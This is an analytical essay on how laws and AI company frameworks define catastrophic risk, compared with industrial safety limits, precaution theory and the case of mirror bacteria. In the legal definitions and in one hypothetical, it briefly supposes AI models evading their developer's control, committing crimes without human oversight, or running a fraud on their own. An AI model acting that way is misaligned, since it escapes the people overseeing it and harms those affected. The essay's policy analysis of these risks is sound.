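Outright bans are rare, and HSE could name only a few. One was on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from solid to vapour, so employers could not reliably keep workers from breathing it. Many chemicals can kill, so severity alone did not justify the ban. HSE reserves bans mainly for hazards that are both severe and so hard to control that no precaution would inspire confidence.

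### The numbers in AI law

Legislators have adopted half of this method in AI laws. They specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe, but not how likely a catastrophe has to be.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Ng and Howard opposed, would have barred companies from releasing a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not state how many casualties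 were "mass", but it did set dollar figures for damage, which would have risen each year with inflation.

After the veto, California passed a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

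*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), records that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed by lowering the number from 100 to 50, while a pending Michigan bill kept it at 100.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" but sets no threshold for that risk in deaths or euros. The serious incidents that companies must report include harm to even one person, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

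AI companies have their own definitions. xAI's framework focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

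| Law or framework | People harmed | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 50, down from 100 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | 50, down from 100 | More than $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number |
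| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The California law's figure of 50 happens to match the HSE benchmark, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so its threshold is lower. The bigger difference is that the law has no equivalent of HSE's frequency limit of once in 5,000 years.

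### The missing frequency

Suppose two developers each estimate the yearly chance that their models will contribute to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. One gets 1 in 100 and the other gets 1 in 100,000. By HSE's benchmark for a chemical site, the first company would be 50 times over the limit and the second would be well below it. Neither company could tell from SB 53 whether its risk is "material". The terms "unreasonable" in SB 1047 and "non-trivial" in xAI's framework have the same problem, and CSIS's comparison of the state laws lists casualties and damage but no probabilities.

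SB 53 sets how much harm counts as catastrophic (N) but leaves the acceptable frequency (F) mostly to the companies it regulates. Large developers must define, publish and follow their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

This vagueness matters less in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047. SB 53's definition determines which risks developers must assess and disclose, but the law doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model, and assessing a risk that turns out to be remote does little harm. Under SB 1047, the same kind of judgment would have decided whether a company could sell its product at all.

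Stating the limit in words instead of numbers also has merit. Courts have long decided negligence suits by asking whether harm was foreseeable and care was reasonable, without setting a percentage. Chemical engineers can count how often a type of valve has failed, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, so a legal limit of 1 in 5,000 might produce only a guess of 1 in 6,000, stated with unwarranted confidence.

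### Proposals to set a probability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest argument for numerical thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They wanted society to decide in advance how likely it would allow a given level of harm to be. A threshold might limit, for example, how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage.

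Koessler and colleagues proposed setting capability thresholds in three steps. A regulator or company first sets the acceptable risk. Analysts then map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, such as the stages between obtaining instructions for a biological weapon and releasing it. Finally, they work out how capable a model could be before the risk along those routes exceeded the limit. Testers can check capability much more easily than risk, so the capability threshold would guide day-to-day decisions. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies had started at the last step, choosing worrying capabilities by asking whether a disaster was possible, mostly without asking how probable it was.

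Numerical risk thresholds set in advance would make it harder for a company with a model ready for release to decide that whatever risk it had found was acceptable. They would also let the company compare different kinds of risk. If it measures both biological and cyber risks in expected deaths, it can see whether it is spending heavily on the smaller one.

But the same limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggested giving different assessors different stages of an attack, so that no one person could steer the total. That would help with deliberate bias, but the estimates would still rest on judgment and modelling rather than on records of past incidents. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

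Even with perfect risk estimates, a legislature would have to choose a threshold, and those used in other industries vary widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are the most lenient, and the Swiss environment office's rules for fixed installations and tunnels are the strictest.

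A risk limit is also hard to interpret without knowing which hazards and what period it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch separately for debris, toxic gas and blast, at 30 in a million each. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which looked three times as lax but barely raised the total from 90. For AI, an annual limit would suit company budgets, but a terrorist might need several years to build a weapon with a model's help, and the attack would then fall outside a one-year count.

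In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley advised regulators to multiply likelihood by impact and to grade deaths on a scale (0–10, 11–100 and so on). They also wanted limits set well below the feared level, as a margin for error. But they expressed their recommended thresholds in words. A model crosses the one for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack. They sketched numerical thresholds for misinformation and for AI that speeds up AI research, but wrote x, y and z in place of the percentages.

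Raman and colleagues said that nobody has reliable likelihoods, so they preferred thresholds that were "good, not perfect" and erred on the side of safety. Outside graders have since begun to mark companies down for omitting numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI no credit for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the company had given figures for deaths and dollar damage but not for what it meant by "non-trivial".

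### Forty-nine deaths and $999 million

One objection to a fixed number of deaths is that it excludes disasters that fall just short of it. Anthropic drafted a federal bill in 2026 with the same figures as California's law. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Rob Thubron joked that killing 49 people and doing $999 million of damage apparently "isn't really a problem".

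SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would meet its threshold. In industrial disasters, the injured can far outnumber the dead. For the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, TU Delft reports an estimated 3,000 people killed and more than 200,000 severely injured.

Another problem with the complaint is that the threshold applies to forecasts of what a model might do, and no analyst can predict deaths precisely enough to tell 49 from 51. A model that could help someone kill 49 people with a nerve agent could probably help kill a few hundred in different wind conditions. The law of homicide, fraud and negligence still applies to harms below the threshold. Every numerical rule treats nearly identical cases differently at its cutoff. For example, a driver going one mile an hour over the speed limit is in hardly more danger than one driving at the limit.

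A legislature that doesn't want a single sharp cutoff can set requirements that increase in steps. In HSE's middle band, companies must do more as the risk grows, and SB 53 allows developers to use several tiers.

The more serious defect is that the definition does not distinguish between harms above the threshold. An incident that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million both count as catastrophic. On an F–N line with a = 1, the second would have to be a million times as rare as the first, and with a = 2, a trillion times. A law with only one threshold cannot set this requirement, so a developer that has shown the risk of 60 deaths to be immaterial has no separate duty to show that the risk of 60 million is much smaller still.

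Extending the British benchmark with a = 1 to the death of all 8 billion people gives a limit of once in 800 billion years. Ng's hypothetical upper limit for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, 1 in 10 million over a century, is equivalent to once in a billion years, or 800 times as often as the benchmark allows. A chance that is tiny by everyday standards can therefore still be too large by the standards of industrial safety. This doesn't refute Ng, because the true chance could be far below his upper limit and because HSE never meant its benchmark to cover extinction.

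Nobody could show by testing that something happens less than once in 800 billion years, so a numerical limit is no longer useful at this scale. HSE accepts that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood". For those, we have to ask whether people could stop the harm once it began.

### Harms that add up slowly

SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it can leave out many deaths. TU Delft puts the Dutch road toll at about 650 deaths a year, thirteen times SB 53's threshold of 50, but hardly any crash kills more than a few people. If cars were a new invention and a law like SB 53 covered them, they could kill that many people every year without any crash reaching the threshold.

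AI could also do harm that adds up over many cases. A popular chatbot whose medical advice killed one user a day would kill 365 people a year. A model that ran a fraud on its own and took $1,000 from each of two million people would do $2 billion of damage. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or two million, because the law does not define "single incident". The vetoed SB 1047 was clearer about cyberattacks, since it counted damage from a "series" of them.

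A rare fault kills more people when a product is more widely used, even if the risk to each user stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a fault that kills someone in 1 of every 100,000 cars each year. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person in a century. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills 100 people a year. Leading AI products have hundreds of millions of users, so a failure that almost no user will encounter could kill many people.

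Supporters of the single-incident rule can answer that slow harms give warning, as electrical fires did, and leave time to improve the rules. An engineered epidemic might not leave that time, so it makes sense to reserve the most drastic powers for dangers of that kind.

That answer works only if another rule covers slow harms, as one does in industrial safety. Regulators there limit the risk to each individual as well as the risk of a large accident, so a plant that killed its neighbours one at a time would still break the law. SB 53 has no such limit on individual risk, so any protection against slow harms has to come from other laws. The single-incident rule is a reasonable way to define an emergency, but it is a poor test of whether AI is dangerous because it leaves out slow harms.

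### Putting a price on lives

A legislature that sets harm to 50 people alongside $1 billion in damage as a threshold seems to value each person at $20 million. The earlier draft of SB 53 used 100 people, which implied $10 million each, so the amendment that made the law stricter also doubled the apparent value of a life. OpenAI's figures imply a value nearer $100 million. Some critics find any such equation of lives with money offensive, and the spread suggests that nobody calculated these values.

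The two figures are alternatives, however. Either 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough to trigger the law's duties, but the law does not otherwise equate the two harms. A damage figure also covers attacks that wreck a power grid or a payment system without directly killing anyone.

A fixed dollar threshold has a weakness that a death count does not, because how much a financial loss matters depends on who bears it. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country could afford to repair infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere. Inflation also lowers the threshold in real terms every year unless the law adjusts for it, as in SB 1047.

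Comparing lives with money is harder to avoid when a regulator decides how much safety to require. HSE openly weighs the cost of a precaution against the deaths it would prevent, and deliberately favours safety in the comparison. It also sets an upper limit on individual risk that normally applies whatever the benefit, because comparing costs and benefits alone would allow any risk if the profits were large enough. A company that refuses to put a value on lives still has to decide when to stop spending on safety, and that decision implies a value that nobody else can examine.

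### Harms that nobody can count in deaths

The American definitions also deliberately leave out discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic debate. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe rather than more immediate problems such as bias and misinformation.

Raman and colleagues consider this focus too narrow. An early draft of their report dealt mainly with malicious use, but after consulting outside experts they added discrimination and economic disruption, reasoning that the most likely damage may come from ordinary AI systems in important roles, which could harm many people gradually. A model that wrongly turns down a million loan applicants would cause no deaths and might cause no property damage, so it would not meet California's definition. The EU's code of practice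 for the largest models does cover risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

An assessor must be able to check whether a threshold has been crossed. Raman and colleagues want thresholds precise enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict on a model. A threshold of fifty casualties nearly meets that standard, but "deterioration of democratic norms", one of their own examples of harm, does not. A government with the power to halt models on that ground could use it against a model whose political answers it disliked.

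Koessler and colleagues would start with deaths and other harms that are easy to measure, and develop measures for the rest. Some measures of discrimination already exist. A regulator can compare how often a lender's model rejects equally creditworthy applicants from different groups, and order the lender to correct any disparity, without first deciding how many unfair refusals are as bad as one death.

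## Whether the harm can be contained or reversed

The death tolls on an F–N curve depend on what people do after an accident starts. Engineers have to assume that an alarm sounds, a valve closes and most of the neighbours get away. For a chemical plant they can base those assumptions on experience. For a new technology the same assumptions are often the shakiest part of the estimate, so they deserve a test of their own. Controllability comes down to four questions:

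1. Can people detect the harm?
2. Can they stop whatever is causing it?
3. Can they keep it from spreading to people and places it has not yet reached?
4. Can they undo it afterwards?

Whether harm can be contained or reversed depends on the time available. Cancers from asbestos usually appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres, so doctors detected the harm too late for many people.

Harms that spread by copying themselves, as an infection or a computer worm does, leave the least time to respond. If the harm doubles every *d* days and the response takes *T* days, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). With a doubling time of three days, a month's delay multiplies it by 2^10, or about a thousand. By contrast, a factory that leaks the same amount of poison every day does only thirty times as much damage in a month as in a day.

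A harm is more usefully called reversible if the survivors can rebuild what they lost and go on living much as before. If reversing it required bringing back the dead, every technology that has ever killed anyone would fail the test.

### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year in separate accidents. Another has a 1 in 80 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and otherwise kills nobody. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year. A risk-averse limit like the Dutch one would be much stricter with the second technology, but even someone who counts every death equally has reasons to treat the two differently, because of controllability.

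The separate accidents let investigators find causes and engineers fix them. If the fixes fail, a government can withdraw the product after a few hundred deaths, so the average of 100 deaths a year lasts only as long as people tolerate it. The other technology gives no such warning before its one accident, which leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

The first average is also more reliable, because a few years of records are enough to measure it. The second depends on the 1 in 80 million estimate, which comes from a model of something that has never happened. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the true risk is a thousand times higher, the second average rises from 100 deaths a year to about 1,100.

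The separate accidents matter no less than the remote catastrophe. They kill people every year, while money spent on preventing the catastrophe may never save anyone. But liability and product standards can deal with the accidents as they occur, whereas any rule against the catastrophe has to work before it happens.

### Finding out too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why regulators often fail when they wait for evidence of harm before acting. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from the roads.

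Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He preferred technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. On this view, reversibility is worth some sacrifice even when nobody can name the harm that might need reversing.

Nuclear weapons show that knowing a technology is dangerous is not enough to contain it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that in January 1946 six governments asked the new United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. But the United States had already bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many countries were unwilling to give up the possibility of building such weapons. Treaties in 1963 and 1970 slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it.

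The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should preserve the option to prevent it later. To do so, they accept a drawback now, such as a delay.

Some made-up figures show how this works. A new technology has a 9 in 10 chance of being harmless, in which case it brings benefits worth $100 million. Otherwise it does $500 million of permanent damage. Launching it now is worth, on average:

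0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $500 million = $40 million

Waiting a year would lose $10 million of the benefits but reveal whether the technology is harmful, so a harmful one would never go on sale. With a 90% chance that the technology is harmless, waiting is worth an average of 0.9 × $90 million, or $81 million. This is more than an immediate launch is worth, though that would also make money on average.

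Now suppose that after a launch people could spot the damage early and repair it for a total of $20 million. Launching immediately is then worth $88 million, and waiting is a mistake. The chance of harm is the same in both cases, and only the cost of correcting it has changed.

The option to wait has value only if the delay produces information. If the facts can be learned only through wide use, waiting a year costs $10 million and produces none. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before a drug reaches them.

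Sunstein added a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He argued that people tend to underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office.

### Accidents that outrun the operators

Sometimes people know about a hazard and still can't stop the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced this to two features of a system. In a *complexly interactive* system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure leads to the next so fast that nobody has time to step in.

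A university is complex, but its parts are loosely coupled, so a problem in one department doesn't need to be fixed immediately. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Four failures caused the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they confused the operators, and the core partly melted.

Perrow concluded that systems with both features will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the staff. He therefore sorted technologies by how many people such an accident could harm and how much it would cost to do without them:

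- He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power.
- He would have restricted some marine transport and genetic engineering, which he thought worth keeping at a lower risk.
- He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants, mining, road traffic and air travel.

Airliners are complex and tightly coupled too, but the alternatives to flying are poor and the industry corrects many of its own mistakes.

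The weak point is that the harm done by alternatives is easy to misjudge. In 1984 the usual substitute for a nuclear power station was a coal plant, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than reactor accidents have.

Engineers have also questioned whether the accidents are inevitable. Perrow argued that backup systems make a plant more complex and so create new ways to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts this but replies that backups are among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. Designers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, or separate parts so that a failure in one does not reach the next. Perrow allowed for complete redesign as an alternative to abandonment. His argument is therefore against a particular design, and it supports a ban only if nobody can find a safer one.

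### A small chance taken repeatedly

A reactor accident, however bad, leaves most of the world able to respond. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses *ruin*, a term from the mathematics of gambling, for harms that don't leave most of the world able to respond. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything has nothing left to bet.

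If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it happens at some point is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A yearly chance of ruin of 1 in 1,000 comes to 1 percent over a decade, 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A society that takes the same risk with ten independent technologies reaches 63 percent in a century. Each decision to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance may look reasonable on its own, but together they make ruin more likely than not.

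Ordinary cost–benefit analysis can miss whether a harm can be contained or reversed because it averages outcomes. If a warehouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, its owner can pay a yearly premium, and the insurer can cover a fire with the premiums of owners whose warehouses didn't burn. Insurance can't cover the loss of the whole world this way, because nobody would be left unharmed to pay for it.

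Taleb and colleagues wanted to forbid any action with a suspected risk of severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. To avoid "paranoia and paralysis", they limited the rule to harms that could spread through the whole system. They applied it to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and cross borders, but not to nuclear energy, whose harm they considered limited and better understood.

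That is almost the reverse of Perrow's ranking, because Perrow looked mainly at whether operators can stop an accident, and Taleb and colleagues at whether the damage can spread. The harm feared from the crops has not appeared so far. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that those on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Defenders of the ban can reply that a ruinous harm never shows up in the record until it happens, but the same reply could be used to dismiss evidence against any suspected risk.

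The formula also assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total risk over all future years stays below 1 in 500. A society can survive indefinitely while taking risks if it reduces them fast enough. It may even have to take some risks, since a technology that adds a small chance of ruin, such as a rocket that deflects asteroids, could remove a larger one.

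### Inventions that anyone could use

Stopping a harm is hardest when any of millions of people could cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none can be put back. His central claim, quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself.

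*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his essay, quotes his definition of devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, or 24 million times the 50-casualty threshold in California's AI law.

The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion. If a tenth of today's 8 billion people could do this and one in a million of them wanted to, 800 people would try. Police who caught 99 percent of them would still miss eight.

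Bostrom thought the present world could not cope, because states can't watch everyone closely enough to prevent such acts, no world authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people will always want to cause destruction even if they die too. He called this the "semi-anarchic default condition". Leaving it would take far more effective policing, stronger global governance, or both, and he discussed constant surveillance of everyone as a possible last resort.

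He acknowledged that such powers could entrench a tyranny, which might be as hard to undo as the disaster the powers were meant to prevent. The hypothesis also cannot be tested in advance, because drawing many white and grey balls does not reveal what remains in the urn. The hypothesis still gives a reason to control ingredients, equipment or the discovery itself, because a rule against use comes too late once the recipe is public and the materials are common.

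### When precaution forbids every option

Bostrom's surveillance state is an example of a wider problem. A rule against any step that might end in disaster may forbid every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein (2002) made this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. A ban on nuclear power may increase coal use and warming. Slow drug approval protects patients from side effects but leaves others untreated.

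Sunstein did not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that version, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is sensible but settles little, because people still have to decide which measures are worth their cost.

Another objection is that if unsupported claims about tiny chances of enormous harm count, the most extreme claim decides every case. Suppose someone claims, without evidence, that a new battery has a one in a trillion chance of preventing 10^16 future people from ever living. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives, enough to outweigh almost any benefit the battery could offer. Someone else can invent an equally bad consequence of banning it.

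The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered both objections in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when worst-case reasoning applies. He began with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for daily life it is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that it would tell a New Yorker to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, held that maximin is reasonable when all of the following are true:

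- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The New Yorker's case fails two of these conditions, because airlines publish their accident rates and the better job matters a great deal. The battery story fails the last condition. If the cautious option also has an unacceptable worst case, maximin no longer automatically favours it, which removes much of the paralysis.

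Much depends on whether the threat is realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of precaution agree a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy, but they have had more trouble telling the two apart. The best available sign that a threat is realistic is probably a known mechanism with steps that scientists can test separately.

Some philosophers think precaution has no single principle of the kind Gardiner was looking for. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. That may be right about caution in general, but a legislator can still use Gardiner's conditions as a checklist.

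*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. People may lack precise probabilities and choose to assume unfavourable ones, or they may know the odds and still care more about the bad outcomes. As the evidence improves, people should give the worst case less extra weight if the first reason is their only one, but not necessarily if they hold the second.

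### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest case for stopping a technology before it exists. Many molecules are *chiral*, meaning that, like hands, they have left and right forms that don't match when laid on top of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A *mirror bacterium* would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to flip all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might.

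In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries asked that nobody create mirror life. Some of them had hoped for years to create it themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) reported in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

A mirror bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients because they have the wrong handedness for it. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in many natural environments and inside animals. Genetic engineers could also enable a mirror strain to consume ordinary glucose.

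Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert parts of the immune system, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host, whether a person, another animal or a plant. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not eat them.

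Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not claim that this would happen.

The proposed safeguards do badly on the four questions. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and another laboratory could remove the dependence fairly easily. Even high-containment laboratories have accidents. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) predicts that after a release, only a few existing antibiotics would work and no vaccine would be ready. New drugs might protect some people, but protecting every affected species would probably be impossible because nobody could deliver treatments across whole ecosystems.

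The benefits are small by comparison. Mirror molecules may work as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria could produce them. But chemists can already make such molecules without a living organism.

Mirror bacteria therefore meet Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, the gains are modest and mostly available by other means, the worst case is unacceptable, and the mechanism behind it is realistic. Not creating them has no comparable worst case. The main doubt is whether every step leading to the worst case would occur outside a laboratory, where scarce food might keep the bacteria rare. Nobody can settle that directly without making mirror bacteria, but researchers can test some steps separately, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The chance to learn more in this way supports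 Sunstein's argument for preserving the option to decide later.

Adamala and colleagues also wanted to stop work before it came close to producing a living mirror cell. They recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and considering checks on purchases of the raw materials. They asked for no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules. Some scientists would stop work earlier, at the mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

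### Decisions since 2024

Scientific bodies have mostly backed the request. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible.

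The United States has gone furthest by prohibiting federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, under its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write the detailed guidance. The prohibition does not cover research funded only by private money, and according to the policy, stopping such work would take further legislation. Purely computational design also remains legal unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list.

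Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, reports that no government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September and that scientists disagree about whether one should. Think Global Health published an argument for moving from self-restraint to law, on the grounds that once the technology works, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

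The American policy also covers work on ordinary pathogens, where the arguments against precaution are stronger. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. This objection barely applies to the rule on mirror organisms, because doctors don't need mirror bacteria to fight any existing disease.

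*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years, so legislators still have time. Collingridge's dilemma is milder here than usual, because scientists used the chemistry to work out the likely harm before any industry depended on the product.

### Four technologies compared

| Technology | Detect? | Stop? | Keep from spreading? | Undo? |
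|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashlight, used in a burglary | Usually, when the owner finds the loss | Yes, by arresting the burglar | Yes, it affects one household | Mostly, by replacing the goods |
| Grid electricity | Yes, at once | Yes, circuit breakers act in a fraction of a second | Usually, though a fault can black out a region | Mostly, except for deaths |
| Aviation | Yes, and flight recorders help explain the cause | Rarely during a crash, but regulators can ground a model | Yes, once the model is grounded | Not the deaths, but engineers can correct the fault |
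| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps, but possibly late | Unlikely after release | Unlikely | Probably not |

Doing badly on one criterion, such as how far failures spread, doesn't justify banning a technology. In August 2003, power line failures in Ohio grew in one afternoon into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of them had power again within a few days, so the fast recovery made up for the wide spread.

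The harm from a plane crash can't be undone, so in aviation the ability to stop further crashes matters more. In October 2018, a faulty flight-control system caused a Boeing 737 MAX to crash near Indonesia, killing 189 people. Regulators let the other aircraft keep flying, and in March 2019 the same system caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157. Governments then grounded the fleet within days, and the crashes stopped. If a mirror bacterium had been spreading during those five months, regulators might have had no way to stop it, so the only dependable time to act would have been before anyone made it.

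## What the technology adds, and what a restriction would cost

Severity and controllability describe a harm, and many ordinary things can contribute to a terrible one. Suppose a man releases nerve gas in a crowded station. Many people die, and the harm can't be reversed. A toy chemistry set got him interested in chemistry, and he learned most of what he knows about it at a public library. If contributing to a catastrophe were enough to justify a restriction, the government would have to ban the toy and close the library.

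If a man uses chemistry he learned in a library to harm people, the library still has two good reasons to stay open. He could have learned the same chemistry elsewhere, so closing the library would hardly have hindered him, and it would have deprived thousands of harmless readers. Whether to restrict a technology therefore also depends on how much it adds to existing dangers and what its other users would lose.

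### The difference a tool makes

*Uplift* is how much a technology raises someone's ability to do harm above what they could do without it. Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. With books and search engines, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so an attack succeeds about once in 1,000 years. An AI model raises the chance to 3 in 10,000. The extra deaths per year are, on average:

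10 × (0.0003 − 0.0001) × 10,000 = 20

Deaths average 30 a year with the model, but banning it would prevent only 20, because the other 10 would happen anyway.

The calculation assumes the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If the model also makes the attack look feasible, so that 20 people a year try it, deaths rise to 60 a year, 50 of them due to the model.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. The model in this example triples a novice's chance of success. Suppose it also raises a trained microbiologist's chance from 20 to 21 percent. That ratio is only 1.05, but the gain of one percentage point is fifty times the novice's, so the model adds as much danger to one expert attempt as to fifty novice attempts. The main trials on AI and biology recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about how much AI helps experts.

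### Where to intervene

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, built a framework for deciding when to restrict what a technology can do. It starts from the steps by which misuse causes harm, which they call the Misuse Chain:

1. Someone acquires the capabilities, usually an AI model plus other things such as ingredients or social media accounts.
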